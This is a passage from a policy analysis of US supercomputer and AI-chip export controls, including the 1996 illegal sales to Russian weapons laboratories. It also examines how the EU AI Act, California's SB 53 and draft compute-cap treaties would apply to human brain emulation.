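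Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson connect the change with moving countries between tiers, but an increase in the performance limit announced on 2 January 2002 took effect 62 days later, so the shorter wait evidently covered performance limits too. Computer performance grows by about 10% in 60 days, and 60 days is a fifteenth of the life of a 30-month limit. The wait gave Congress time to object before machines left the country, but a fixed wait uses up a larger share of a limit's useful life when the limit is set only slightly above the performance of current computers.

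### Between the uncontrollable and the dangerous

Goodman and colleagues tried to find a sounder basis for choosing a limit. They started from three premises: some problems that matter to national security require powerful computers, some hostile countries can use the answers, and the computers have features that let governments control them. Export controls have no justification if either of the first two premises is false, and they can't work if the third is false.

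A valid limit has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the performance of the best computer that governments cannot control, either because hostile countries build it themselves or because too many sellers supply it to too many buyers. The study judged controllability by a machine's size and price, the number sold, the variety of dealers and the ease of upgrading it. It assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after going on sale, when early buyers began to replace their machines and manufacturers lost track of the old ones. On this basis it put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and over 16,000 before the end of the decade.

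To find the ceiling, the researchers asked weapons designers and other military users for the smallest machine that could usefully do each job, and looked up its rating. To be useful, a machine often had to finish in time, since a code that takes a month to break may be worthless if the enemy changes it daily. Several research and design jobs needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting and defence against cruise missiles, needed about 10,000. A limit just under 7,000 would allow some more trade while adding almost no military capability beyond what machines of 4,000 already provided. The researchers saw little reason to choose a limit between 7,000 and 10,000, because it would make a whole cluster of military uses possible in return for only a few sales.

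The floor rises as computers improve. The ceiling tends to fall as programmers find ways to do the same job with less computing, although new and more demanding uses can raise it again. Once the floor rises above the computing power a particular use needs, export controls can no longer keep that use out of anyone's reach. When this has happened for every use that matters, no valid limit is left, because any limit high enough to enforce would be too high to restrict any of them.

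By 1995, computers too widely available to control were already powerful enough for most military uses. Goodman and colleagues found that basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls, no longer required a computer that the controls could restrict. A large share of the roughly 600 military research and testing jobs they examined needed less than 1,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). American engineers had designed the F-22, their most advanced fighter aircraft, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

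In January 1996 the government set a civilian limit of 7,000, which matched the study's analysis, and a military limit of 2,000, which was well below the floor, in a range the study called uncontrollable. GAO found in 1998 that officials could neither explain nor document how they had chosen the military limit. One defence of it is that a limit can still be useful if it prompts officials to look closely at a buyer, even if a determined buyer could get round it.

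GAO also criticized the study for not estimating the cost of tracking computers, although the study's definition of "uncontrollable" depended on that cost. GAO noted too that the study's figures for how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and that it had not assessed what particular countries could use the machines for. The study's principal author replied that the US government did not systematically collect that information. When Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) applied the same test again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, they asked the government for this intelligence and received few answers. The study's method for choosing a limit was sound, but the numbers available for it were uncertain.

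An exemption for brain emulation based on size alone would have to permit machines large enough to run an emulation but too small for dangerous AI. The simplest human emulation needs about sixty times the computing speed that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. If their limit is roughly right, no size meets both conditions, and an emulation on a machine above the limit would need some other kind of exemption.

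### Clusters and desktops

Export officials rated computers one at a time, but a buyer could connect many small ones into a cluster and divide a problem among them. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and Livermore confirmed this in February 2000. When the government raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS that August, such clusters had already reached two and a half times that level. GAO also includes a picture of a cluster built from such parts at India's Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research, but does not state its performance.

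The combined rating of 41 ordinary Pentium III computers from 1999 was about 70,000 MTOPS, but none of them needed a licence because each was far below any limit for a civilian buyer. Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". By 2004, between 16 and 32 new desktops together reached the licensing limit of 190,000 MTOPS, and even one had a rating at least three times the 1996 military limit.

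Adding up processor ratings overstates a cluster's performance, however, because its processors exchange data over a network much slower than the connections inside a supercomputer. The slower network hardly matters for a problem that splits into independent parts, such as trying millions of possible keys to a code, but it matters a great deal when every part constantly needs data from the others, as in many simulations of flowing air or exploding metal. MTOPS had no formula for networked machines.

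Running a cluster was also harder than building one. Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move the data by hand. Cray argued in the 1990s that the labour of assembling workstations and rewriting programs for them would cost far more than buying its machine. Cray had a commercial interest in this argument, but Goodman and colleagues also thought such obstacles mattered. They would have kept a use on the protected list if a foreign laboratory needed great effort to achieve it with uncontrolled machines, because they considered the delay and expense worth imposing.

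Brain emulation places heavy demands on the links between a cluster's computers because neurons send signals all over the brain. For a drafter worried about secret emulation or AI training on scattered small machines, the speed of those links would be a better guide to the danger than the number of chips. GAO recorded a related proposal to restrict the switches and cables that connect computers. Critics replied that foreign suppliers sold them cheaply.

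### Availability in place of a security analysis

The 1997 law required the president to explain, before raising the limits, whether foreign buyers could get such computers elsewhere, what military uses the machines had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO examined the president's reports from 1999 and 2000 and found that they did not explain the effect on security.

In July 1999 the administration conceded that computers at every performance level had some military use, so it could not set a limit below which they were harmless. It justified the new limits by saying that computers below them were too widely available to control. GAO objected that no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable", and that the evidence was weaker than the administration's report implied. Eight-processor Intel machines had reached the market only that summer. The Defense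 Department said that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry forecast it had used was for about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor ones in 2000. Customers also still had to go back to the manufacturer to add a Pentium III to one of the larger machines.

The president's report of August 2000 was no more complete. It mentioned 22 of the 172 military applications that a study for the Commerce and Defense departments had identified as running on computers up to the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. Uses at around that level included advanced aircraft design and calculating the effect of blasts on underground structures. The report did not say what Russia or China might gain from these uses.

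The Commerce Department replied that availability was a matter of judgement. It had earlier called the usual test, whether foreign companies sold equivalent machines, a relic of the Cold War that made little sense in a global market. Both departments argued that the main security issue was the health of the American computer industry, on which the armed forces depended. Manufacturers similarly argued that foreign sales paid for research on the next generation of machines, and that if American companies lost those sales, their rivals would spend the money on research instead.

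The evidence for that argument was weaker than its supporters suggested. Between January 1996 and September 1997, only about 6% of American high-performance computer exports went to the third tier. China bought about 3% of all American exports of computers and components in 2004. In 1998 GAO found only three foreign companies competing worldwide, all in Japan, which also had export controls. Much of the "foreign availability" consisted of American chips sold abroad.

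The government's argument about what it could control was stronger, and GAO's own evidence about clusters supported it. If a foreign laboratory could reach 70,000 MTOPS with off-the-shelf parts, refusing it an eight-processor server achieved little. GAO seems to have wanted the government to admit this and plan for the military consequences. It recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures the country needed against rivals with better computers. The department replied that it already assessed foreign threats continuously, but gave GAO no evidence that it had assessed this one.

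By January 2001 Clinton, who had raised the limit more than any other president, wanted to abolish the controls, arguing that no meaningful standard existed for them. The 1997 law prevented this, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. Officials therefore kept raising the limit.

### Changing the measure

GAO collected twelve ideas for fixing or replacing the system. One was a limit on the number of processors, which would not need revising as processors became faster, but engineers could not agree on what counted as one processor. Another would have required a licence only for machines fast enough to join a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which academics update twice a year. A third would have lifted controls on any chip that had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. One official objected that a limit based on sales had nothing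 to do with national security.

That objection is decisive when the limit is meant to cap AI. A moving limit makes sense for preserving a lead over rivals, because a lead is relative. But the amount of computing needed to train a dangerous AI system or run an emulation does not rise when computers get faster. A limit tied to a ranking of computers would therefore soon allow both the dangerous training and the emulation.

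The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, chose a new formula in December 2005, and the United States replaced MTOPS with it in 2006. The formula, "adjusted peak performance", counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, and gives the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of FLOP/s. It counts vector processors at 90% of their peak speed and all other processors at 30%. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and were used in the classic Crays. The weights partly corrected the earlier practice of treating different designs as equal.

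The new measure still depended on peak arithmetic speed. In 2001, a panel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had concluded that no single measure could capture a system's performance and that the government should drop the controls. The new formula was also based on 64-bit arithmetic. This was not a concern in 2005, but AI developers later found that they could train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and the formula does not count operations on those.

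### AI chips since 2022

When the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, it therefore needed another measure. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions, and its score was 4,992 because it did 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

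Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was almost the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the much faster H100 in the same way to make the H800. The department responded in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test, keeping the score, and adding a measure of performance per square millimetre of chip, so that manufacturers could not avoid the controls by dividing the same computing power among smaller chips. One of the new limits began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368.

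The export limit again measured arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, which users also cared about. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but moves data to and from its memory about a fifth faster. This makes it good at running trained AI models. It would also suit brain emulation better than its score suggests, since large brain models spend much of their time waiting for memory.

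*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this kind of limit cannot keep dangerous AI from an adversary. Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the rules, and Ukraine's armed forces use small models on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as a single H200, a successor to the H100. The Ukrainian example is stronger because DeepSeek used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so its success may show only that the rule was badly designed.

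Politics, as well as technology, moved the limits. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that gave allies easy access to AI chips, denied them to countries of concern and set quotas for everybody else. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomatic relations. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip, and that summer it agreed to grant them in return for a share of the company's revenue. In December it approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers on similar terms. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit.

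Gupta and Reddie trace these reversals to the lack of a settled definition of the harm the controls are meant to prevent. Without one, they argue, officials can renegotiate the threshold whenever commercial priorities change, and nobody can show that the new one is wrong. GAO made a similar complaint about MTOPS 25 years earlier. Gupta and Reddie would base limits on regular tests of what AI systems can do.

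A January 2026 rule turned the H200 decision into numerical limits. Chips that score 4,800 or more still need a licence for China, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The second condition finally adds memory to the measure. Like the limits of 1999 and 2000, the new ones are just above an existing product. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

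Large AI chips should be easier to control than the servers of the 1990s, because few companies can make them and buyers need thousands. But consumer hardware keeps getting faster. In October 2022, the month of the first rule, Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games. It scored about 5,300 and escaped control only because its links to other chips were slow. When the department dropped the link test a year later, the card came under the rules, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for gamers in China.

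## The civilian sales exemption and the Russian weapons laboratories

The export rules of January 1996 let civilian buyers in Russia, China and the other third-tier countries buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000. The higher limit applied only to civilian end uses, and the seller had to judge whether a buyer met that condition. By the end of the year, Silicon Graphics and a Russian subsidiary of IBM had shipped computers to two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences. Russia's minister of atomic energy said the laboratories needed them to maintain old warheads by simulation, which the test ban allowed.

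### Sellers screen the buyers

According to GAO, officials had assigned countries to the four tiers using six criteria: their weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, export controls, relations with the United States, any UN sanctions and their record under earlier licences. Second-tier countries, in Latin America, Asia, Africa and eastern Europe, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence. The speed limit depended on the buyer only in the third tier.

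The Clinton administration kept the lower limit for military and weapons buyers because it did not want American companies to help them, even with machines that were hard to control.

Previously, government officials had checked the buyer when a company applied for a licence. Now the exporter had to screen the buyer and the purpose, decide whether the sale needed a licence, and keep records. Approved licences fell by about 90% between fiscal 1995 and 1997, and almost 96% of exports over about two years required no individual licence. Most of these sales were of little concern because first-tier countries bought 72% of the machines, but 77 went to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Industry and government officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian buyers from military ones in some countries, particularly China. Some companies did not know who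 their final customers were, and one recorded the purpose of several overseas sales as "resale".

A separate rule required exporters to get a licence for any item that they knew, or had reason to know, would contribute directly or indirectly to nuclear weapons work. The civilian exemption therefore never allowed a weapons laboratory to buy a computer for work on warheads.

### Four servers and seventeen IBM computers

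The Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb at Arzamas-16, a laboratory in the closed city of Sarov. Chelyabinsk-70, in Snezhinsk, was the country's other leading weapons laboratory. Both first tried to buy American computers through licensed sales. Convex, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, applied to sell them three machines, and in February 1996 IBM applied to sell one to Arzamas-16. According to press reports, the computers were meant for monitoring groundwater and air pollution.

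Convex was ready to accept a security plan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The weather centre in Delhi had obtained its Cray on such terms, but it had one main task and did not maintain warheads. GAO later asked how any plan could detect a switch from civilian to weapons work inside a weapons laboratory. In October 1996 the Commerce Department returned the pending applications without action, saying it had too little information about how the buyers would use the machines. By then, American computers had been shipped to both laboratories without licences.

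The table combines details from the Justice Department statement in the USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and from Diamond's *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1997).

| | Silicon Graphics | IBM East Europe/Asia |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Chelyabinsk-70 | Arzamas-16 |
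| Machines | Four Power Challenge L servers | Sixteen RS/6000 model 7013-591 computers with two high-speed switches, then one model 9076-308 |
| Value | $650,000 | About $2.1 million |
| Reported combined speed | More than 4,400 MTOPS | 10,000 MTOPS |
| Buyer named in the sale | The laboratory, under its formal name | Ofort, a Russian company |
| Left for the laboratory | September 1996 | October 1996 and February 1997 |
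| Penalties | $1 million criminal, $182,000 civil | $8.5 million criminal, $171,000 civil |

The speeds are uncertain. GAO estimated that Chelyabinsk-70 could reach about 9,000 MTOPS by clustering its new machines, twice Diamond's figure. Even Diamond's figure is higher than GAO's estimate for earlier machines, which was that no Russian weapons laboratory was likely to have had more than about 3,500 MTOPS.

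Silicon Graphics shipped the servers under the exemption, using a general licence, a standing permission for computers that met the conditions. According to the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the servers did not meet them. The buyer had said it would model water pollution and the atmosphere and study the safety of nuclear power plants. The company checked the government's list of parties denied export privileges and did not find the buyer there. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that the law required exporters to know their customers, and that the company should have called the department if it was unsure.

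The buyer's formal name was the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said the company had been "naïve" not to know this was Chelyabinsk-70. The company could easily have found out. Johnston notes that a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and that the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. In a February statement, Silicon Graphics (1997) admitted that it had not asked "the right questions" or brought the sale to senior management.

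IBM's subsidiary knew that Arzamas-16 did research on nuclear explosives. It had been negotiating with the laboratory since early 1995 through an agent called Jet InfoSystems. IBM planned to ship its first machine from Germany, but the German government refused permission in May 1996. At about that time, the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet, about a network of computers. It arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility.

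In September the subsidiary sold Ofort sixteen computers, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. They went from an IBM site in Europe to a freight company in the Netherlands, then by truck to the laboratory. The subsidiary told IBM's headquarters that the computers were for oil-field research, as Miller reported in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (1998). In November, a month after the Commerce Department turned down the licence application, a subsidiary employee helped install them.

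American officials learned of the sales on 13 January 1997, when Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's minister of atomic energy, announced at a press conference that his ministry had acquired American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. Physics Today observed that the United States might never have known without such boasting. IBM's seventeenth computer still left the Netherlands for Arzamas-16 in February. The New York Times reported the sixteen-computer sale only in October, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997).

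IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid about four times what it had earned from the sales. Silicon Graphics settled in 2003, more than six years after its shipment. Its penalty was less than twice the price of the servers, and part of it was for other violations. The government also barred IBM's subsidiary from exporting for two years and Silicon Graphics from exporting to Russia for three, but suspended both bans.

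Russia refused to return the IBM machines. In 1999, after two years of negotiation, it moved the sixteen computers to a civilian computing centre that was also in Sarov, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reports.

### Russia's argument for having the machines

Mikhailov had already tried openly to buy a more powerful computer for weapons work. In the early summer of 1996 he wrote to the American energy secretary to complain about export restrictions and ask for talks about a Convex SPP 2000, which could reach 22,275 MTOPS with its maximum of 64 processors. He told the Americans that this computer would help maintain Russia's nuclear weapons, while the machines in the pending applications would do civilian work.

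His argument closely followed the American case for stockpile stewardship. A letter published in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026) shows that Clinton told President Boris Yeltsin in August 1995 that the United States could accept a complete ban under certain conditions, including stewardship and the right to withdraw.

On 14 May 1996 Russia's representative in Geneva, Grigori Berdennikov, announced conditions much like the American safeguards. According to the United Nations' *Ministers from Brazil, United Kingdom among Speakers As 1996 Session Resumes* (1996), he said that Russia would have to keep maintaining its weapons and would preserve a test site. Russia might treat a decline in any key weapon type's safety or reliability as a threat to its supreme interests. If it found no other way to restore confidence in the weapon, he said, it would withdraw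 from the treaty and test.

Russia lacked the computers for such a programme. One American energy official told GAO that Russia had never built a machine faster than 2,000 MTOPS. Russia said American officials had promised it access to supercomputers if it signed the treaty, but the Clinton administration denied this.

The released American papers contain no such promise, though one could have been made orally. Clinton's letter offered more contact between the two countries' laboratories. Draft ground rules from October 1995 permitted unclassified work on weapon safety, security and basic physics, but prohibited activities directly applicable to weapons design or to improving weapons' military performance. An accompanying list of possible subjects included lasers and models of ageing materials, but not the supply of supercomputers. The drafts also delayed any cooperation until after the treaty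 was signed, which may have encouraged Russian officials to see cooperation as offered in exchange for signing.

The two countries did work together on simulation. In an interview published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Lev Ryabev, a former official of the Russian atomic ministry, recalled joint work on computing and modelling for stockpile stewardship. But American officials refused to supply the machines. In December 1996 the State Department told the Russian ministry that the applications were inconsistent with a policy against exports that directly or indirectly supported nuclear weapons work.

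American export rules let the government refuse a licence for any item intended for the design, testing or "maintenance" of a nuclear explosive device. The test ban allowed Russia to maintain its warheads by simulation, but Russia could not lawfully obtain American computers for the work. The two sets of rules were formally consistent, because permitting an activity does not oblige other countries to sell the equipment for it. Export controls could likewise keep AI chips from an emulation project that a compute cap exempted.

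The American boundary between safety and performance was also hard to apply. Officials would help Russia keep its weapons safe but would not help improve their performance. Los Alamos defined performance as a weapon's ability to operate as specified, and GAO called this essentially equivalent to reliability. The United States was buying supercomputers to preserve the reliability of its own weapons.

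There was a security argument for selling Russia the computers. Russia had threatened to resume testing if it lost confidence in a key weapon, and a 1998 Department of Energy study concluded that faster computers could increase that confidence. It also predicted that they would contribute less to Russia's nuclear programme than to China's, because Russia already had extensive test experience. But Russia could also have used the computers to assess new warhead designs, and an American supplier could not easily have prevented it. Refusing to sell them was defensible as long as nobody could credibly supervise their use, but it denied Russia the kind of substitute for testing that the United States considered essential for itself.

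### Notice before a sale, a visit afterwards

Congress returned part of the screening to the government. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, and Ronald Dellums, its senior Democrat, sponsored an amendment to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. The amendment introduced the ten days' notice for sales to third-tier countries, even to civilian buyers. Five agencies reviewed each sale, and the exporter needed a licence if any of them objected.

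The act also required post-shipment verification of every such computer, meaning that officials had to visit after the sale to check where the machine was and what it was used for. The White House threatened a veto, then withdrew the threat. Clinton signed the act on 18 November 1997, three weeks after the press revealed IBM's sixteen-computer sale.

Johnston reports that the Commerce Department's draft rules would have let buyers report their own use of supercomputers. Computer companies objected that the department could not enforce a reporting duty on foreigners, and one executive called the idea "wacko". Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project objected for the opposite reason, complaining that the department was treating supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods".

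Verification visits usually confirmed only that a computer was present. Staff at the Department of Energy's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was being used for, and that the visiting officials had no training specific to computers. Experts could learn more by examining its data, but this would be expensive and intrusive. Licences could still impose stricter safeguards, but Commerce officials said that they no longer reviewed computer logs, made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded monitoring as ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

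Some governments would not admit the inspectors. China allowed no visits until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them. Britain, France and Germany did their own checks and gave the Americans the results. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite January 2002 testimony that officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, although some concerned computers no longer fast enough to fall under the export controls. China was still denying access to some of the advanced computers.

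The Clinton administration argued that it would be wasteful to visit every site regardless of the buyer's business or its record on earlier visits. In 1999 Congress partly accepted this argument and let the threshold for visits rise with the threshold for advance notice. But in May 2003, four months after Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty, the House refused to repeal the 1997 controls.

The Bureau of Export Administration reviewed 400 post-shipment checks on exports in fiscal 1998, and six of them led to further enforcement action. It is unclear from this record how useful the visits were, because most buyers may have been honest, or most checks may have been too superficial to expose the dishonest ones.

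Visits that establish only where a machine is can still help enforce a rule about who may have it. An inspector who asked Ofort to show the sixteen IBM computers would have discovered that they were missing. Enforcing a rule about how the owner uses a machine requires more than checking its location, because weapons simulation and pollution research can run on the same computer in the same room. Under an emulation exemption, a visit could confirm that an approved laboratory still had its chips, but not what they were computing.

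### The exemption, the screening and the guidance

In the autumn of 1996 the two laboratories were trying to buy American computers. The government blocked the sales for which Convex and IBM sought licences, but Silicon Graphics screened its own customer and shipped. This is strong evidence that the screening was at fault. The exemption's wording did not permit either illegal sale, but it removed the government's review before shipment. Milhollin told Congress that the exporter "makes money if it closes its eyes and holds its nose", and the exemption left the exporter to decide whether to approve the buyer.

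Better guidance might have prevented the Silicon Graphics sale. The government expected companies to recognise weapons laboratories, but the list that Silicon Graphics checked omitted one of the most prominent in Russia. The Commerce Department had published warning signs for exporters and invited them to ask about doubtful buyers, but a company that saw nothing suspicious had no reason to ask. The government could have remedied this at little cost by publishing a single list of prohibited buyers under all their names.

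A list of military buyers would not have solved the whole problem, even at Silicon Graphics. The Bureau of Export Administration also accused the company of using the exemption three times, in April 1996 and January 1997, to send processors to Israel's Ministry of Defense, which any exporter would recognise as a military buyer without a list.

Guidance would have made even less difference to IBM's subsidiary, which knew who the real customer was and sold through an intermediary, Ofort, after seeking a licence. The 1997 act might have missed that sale too. A false notice would have named Ofort as the customer, and the subsidiary might not have had to send a notice at all. If the total of 10,000 MTOPS reported for the IBM equipment is right, its seventeen computers averaged about 600 MTOPS each, far below the 2,000 at which notice was required. To catch the sale, officials would have needed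 to count the network as one machine or connect Ofort with the laboratory that Germany had already refused to supply.

In August 2000 the government gave civilian and military buyers the same, higher limit, without having found a reliable way to tell them apart.

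## How current AI compute limits and draft treaties would treat an emulation

No government has yet banned AI training above a fixed amount of computing, and such bans exist only as drafts by researchers and campaigners. The European Union and California use fixed amounts only to decide which developers have extra duties. Whether any of these laws or drafts would cover an emulation depends mostly on how the text defines AI and training, and on whether it counts the computing used to build a model, to run it, or both.

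### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The EU's AI Act is binding law and entered into force on 1 August 2024, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU amended it in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, to simplify its implementation. Under the Act, officials presume that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train such a model, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

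A human emulation could count as a general-purpose model, because the main test is whether a model shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. Other developers must also be able to build the model into their own products, which is less obviously true of a copy of one person. Only the computing used for training counts toward the threshold. If the builders took most of the emulation's parameters directly from a brain scan, little of their computing would count, however long the emulation ran.

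Many emulation projects would escape the Act anyway. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the clause that excludes AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 says this is to respect the freedom of science, and that research aimed at a product is also outside the Act until somebody sells the product or puts it into service. The exclusion depends on end use, so a hospital laboratory that built an emulation to study epilepsy would qualify. An emulated scientist who did only AI safety research probably would too, but would lose the exclusion if they also advised a bank.

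The organisation that benefits from the exclusion is the first to judge whether it applies, as with the American computer exports of 1996. A mistake would be less serious here, because a developer who wrongly claimed the exclusion would have skipped tests and reports rather than broken a ban.

California's law, SB 53, has a higher threshold and a narrower definition. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers "foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The most extensive duties apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

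Under California's SB 53, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An emulation would not meet the first condition if its builders fitted it only to scans and recordings of one brain. A university laboratory would also fall far below the revenue threshold. However, the legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

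### Two drafts with one definition of AI

Two of the draft bans share much of their wording but differ over who makes decisions and which research to restrict. Below, "the MIRI agreement" refers to the one that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025. "The annotated treaty" refers to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

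Both define AI as a computational system that performs "tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions" in the physical, social or online world. A working human emulation would meet this definition even if it could not form new memories. A mouse emulation finding its way through a virtual maze probably would too, but a model of a patch of brain tissue that performs no task probably would not.

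Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that the definition, which they adapted from an American bill to protect AI whistleblowers, is "possibly too broad". They would like to leave out spellcheckers, image recognition and other obviously safe software. They kept the definition wide because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another route. The same reasoning counts against exempting emulation simply because it uses a different method, which is the exemption a lawyer might think of first.

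Neither draft treats a human-level emulation as a superintelligence, which both define as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. But both require the other states to presume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence, and this presumption could matter more than the definition. Those states may then respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. An emulation team that misread the limits could not rebut the presumption just by saying that it was doing neuroscience.

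### When fitting a brain model becomes a training run

An emulation could meet the definition of AI and still be lawful. Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but neither limits how much computing a finished AI may use. An emulation could run for years in a monitored facility if neither building nor running it counted as training.

A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradient descent or by any other search or learning method. Parameters are the settings that govern how information passes through a neural network, which also fairly describes the connection strengths in an emulation. A real project would probably calculate each strength from the size of the corresponding connection in a scan, and also adjust the strengths until the model reproduced recordings from a living brain. The adjustment would be a training run, but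 the calculation probably would not, because it doesn't optimise anything.

The limit would allow little computation for fitting a model to recordings. At 10^18 operations per simulated second, a team comparing its model with an hour of recordings could simulate that hour 277 times before reaching 10^24 FLOP, and fewer if it also had to compute gradients. At 10^22 operations per simulated second, it would reach the limit after simulating 100 seconds.

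Both drafts count the total operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so the official count could exceed the number of operations performed. The drafts give no conversion rate, but they measure chip performance by multiplying speed by bit length. If operations were converted the same way, each operation on 64-bit numbers, which are common in scientific computing, would count as four, and the 277 passes would fall to 69.

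If the changes that a running emulation makes to its own connections also count as optimisation by a learning method, its entire run counts as training. Officials might then apply the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for "post-training", which is training done after a model's initial training. An emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s would reach that limit in 28 hours. A narrower reading is more natural, because the processes that the drafts list, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are things developers deliberately do to a model. But the wording allows either reading, and a project that needed a decade of funding could hardly rely on the narrower one.

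### Sixteen chips and "every supercomputer"

The hardware limit is easier to apply. Both drafts rate an H100 at 990 trillion FLOP/s, so sixteen of them reach

16 × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

An emulation that needs 10^18 FLOP/s would exceed this limit by a factor of 63 and require at least 1,010 chips. One that needs 10^22 FLOP/s would exceed it by a factor of 631,000 and require about ten million chips.

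Even the smaller number is too low, because it is calculated for chips that always run at full speed and leaves out memory. The simplest human emulation in the 2008 roadmap needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model alone would take 100,000 chips. Running the emulation 63 times more slowly would bring its arithmetic within the limit, but sixteen chips hold only 1.28 terabytes.

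Specialised hardware would not avoid the rule. Both drafts give "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, and their definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes if it could be effectively repurposed for AI. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement compares sixteen H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. That limit is already twice the one the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues think it might have to fall to eight.

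An owner who crosses the limit may keep the chips but must house them in a declared facility, where inspectors check what the chips are doing with the help of cameras and power measurements. The owner must switch the chips off unless the inspectors can establish that they are not doing prohibited work. The emulation's builders would therefore need to show that their machine was running a brain model and not training an AI.

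Both drafts suggest operating restrictions to make such checks easier, but some would hinder emulation. The authority could slow the connections between chips, since AI training currently needs much faster connections than running a trained model does. An emulation needs fast connections just to run, so it would look like training by this test, and the restriction would severely slow it. The authority could also limit memory bandwidth, which is already a bottleneck for large brain models.

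Another option is to restrict the numerical precision of calculations, "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". AI developers mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so inspectors could accept a machine as a scientific computer if it were fast only on 64-bit numbers. This might give an emulation project the simple way to prove compliance that it needs, but the project would need much more hardware. An H100 manages at most about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, so an emulation at 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 15,000 chips for the arithmetic. Its numbers would also take up four times as much memory as 16-bit ones.

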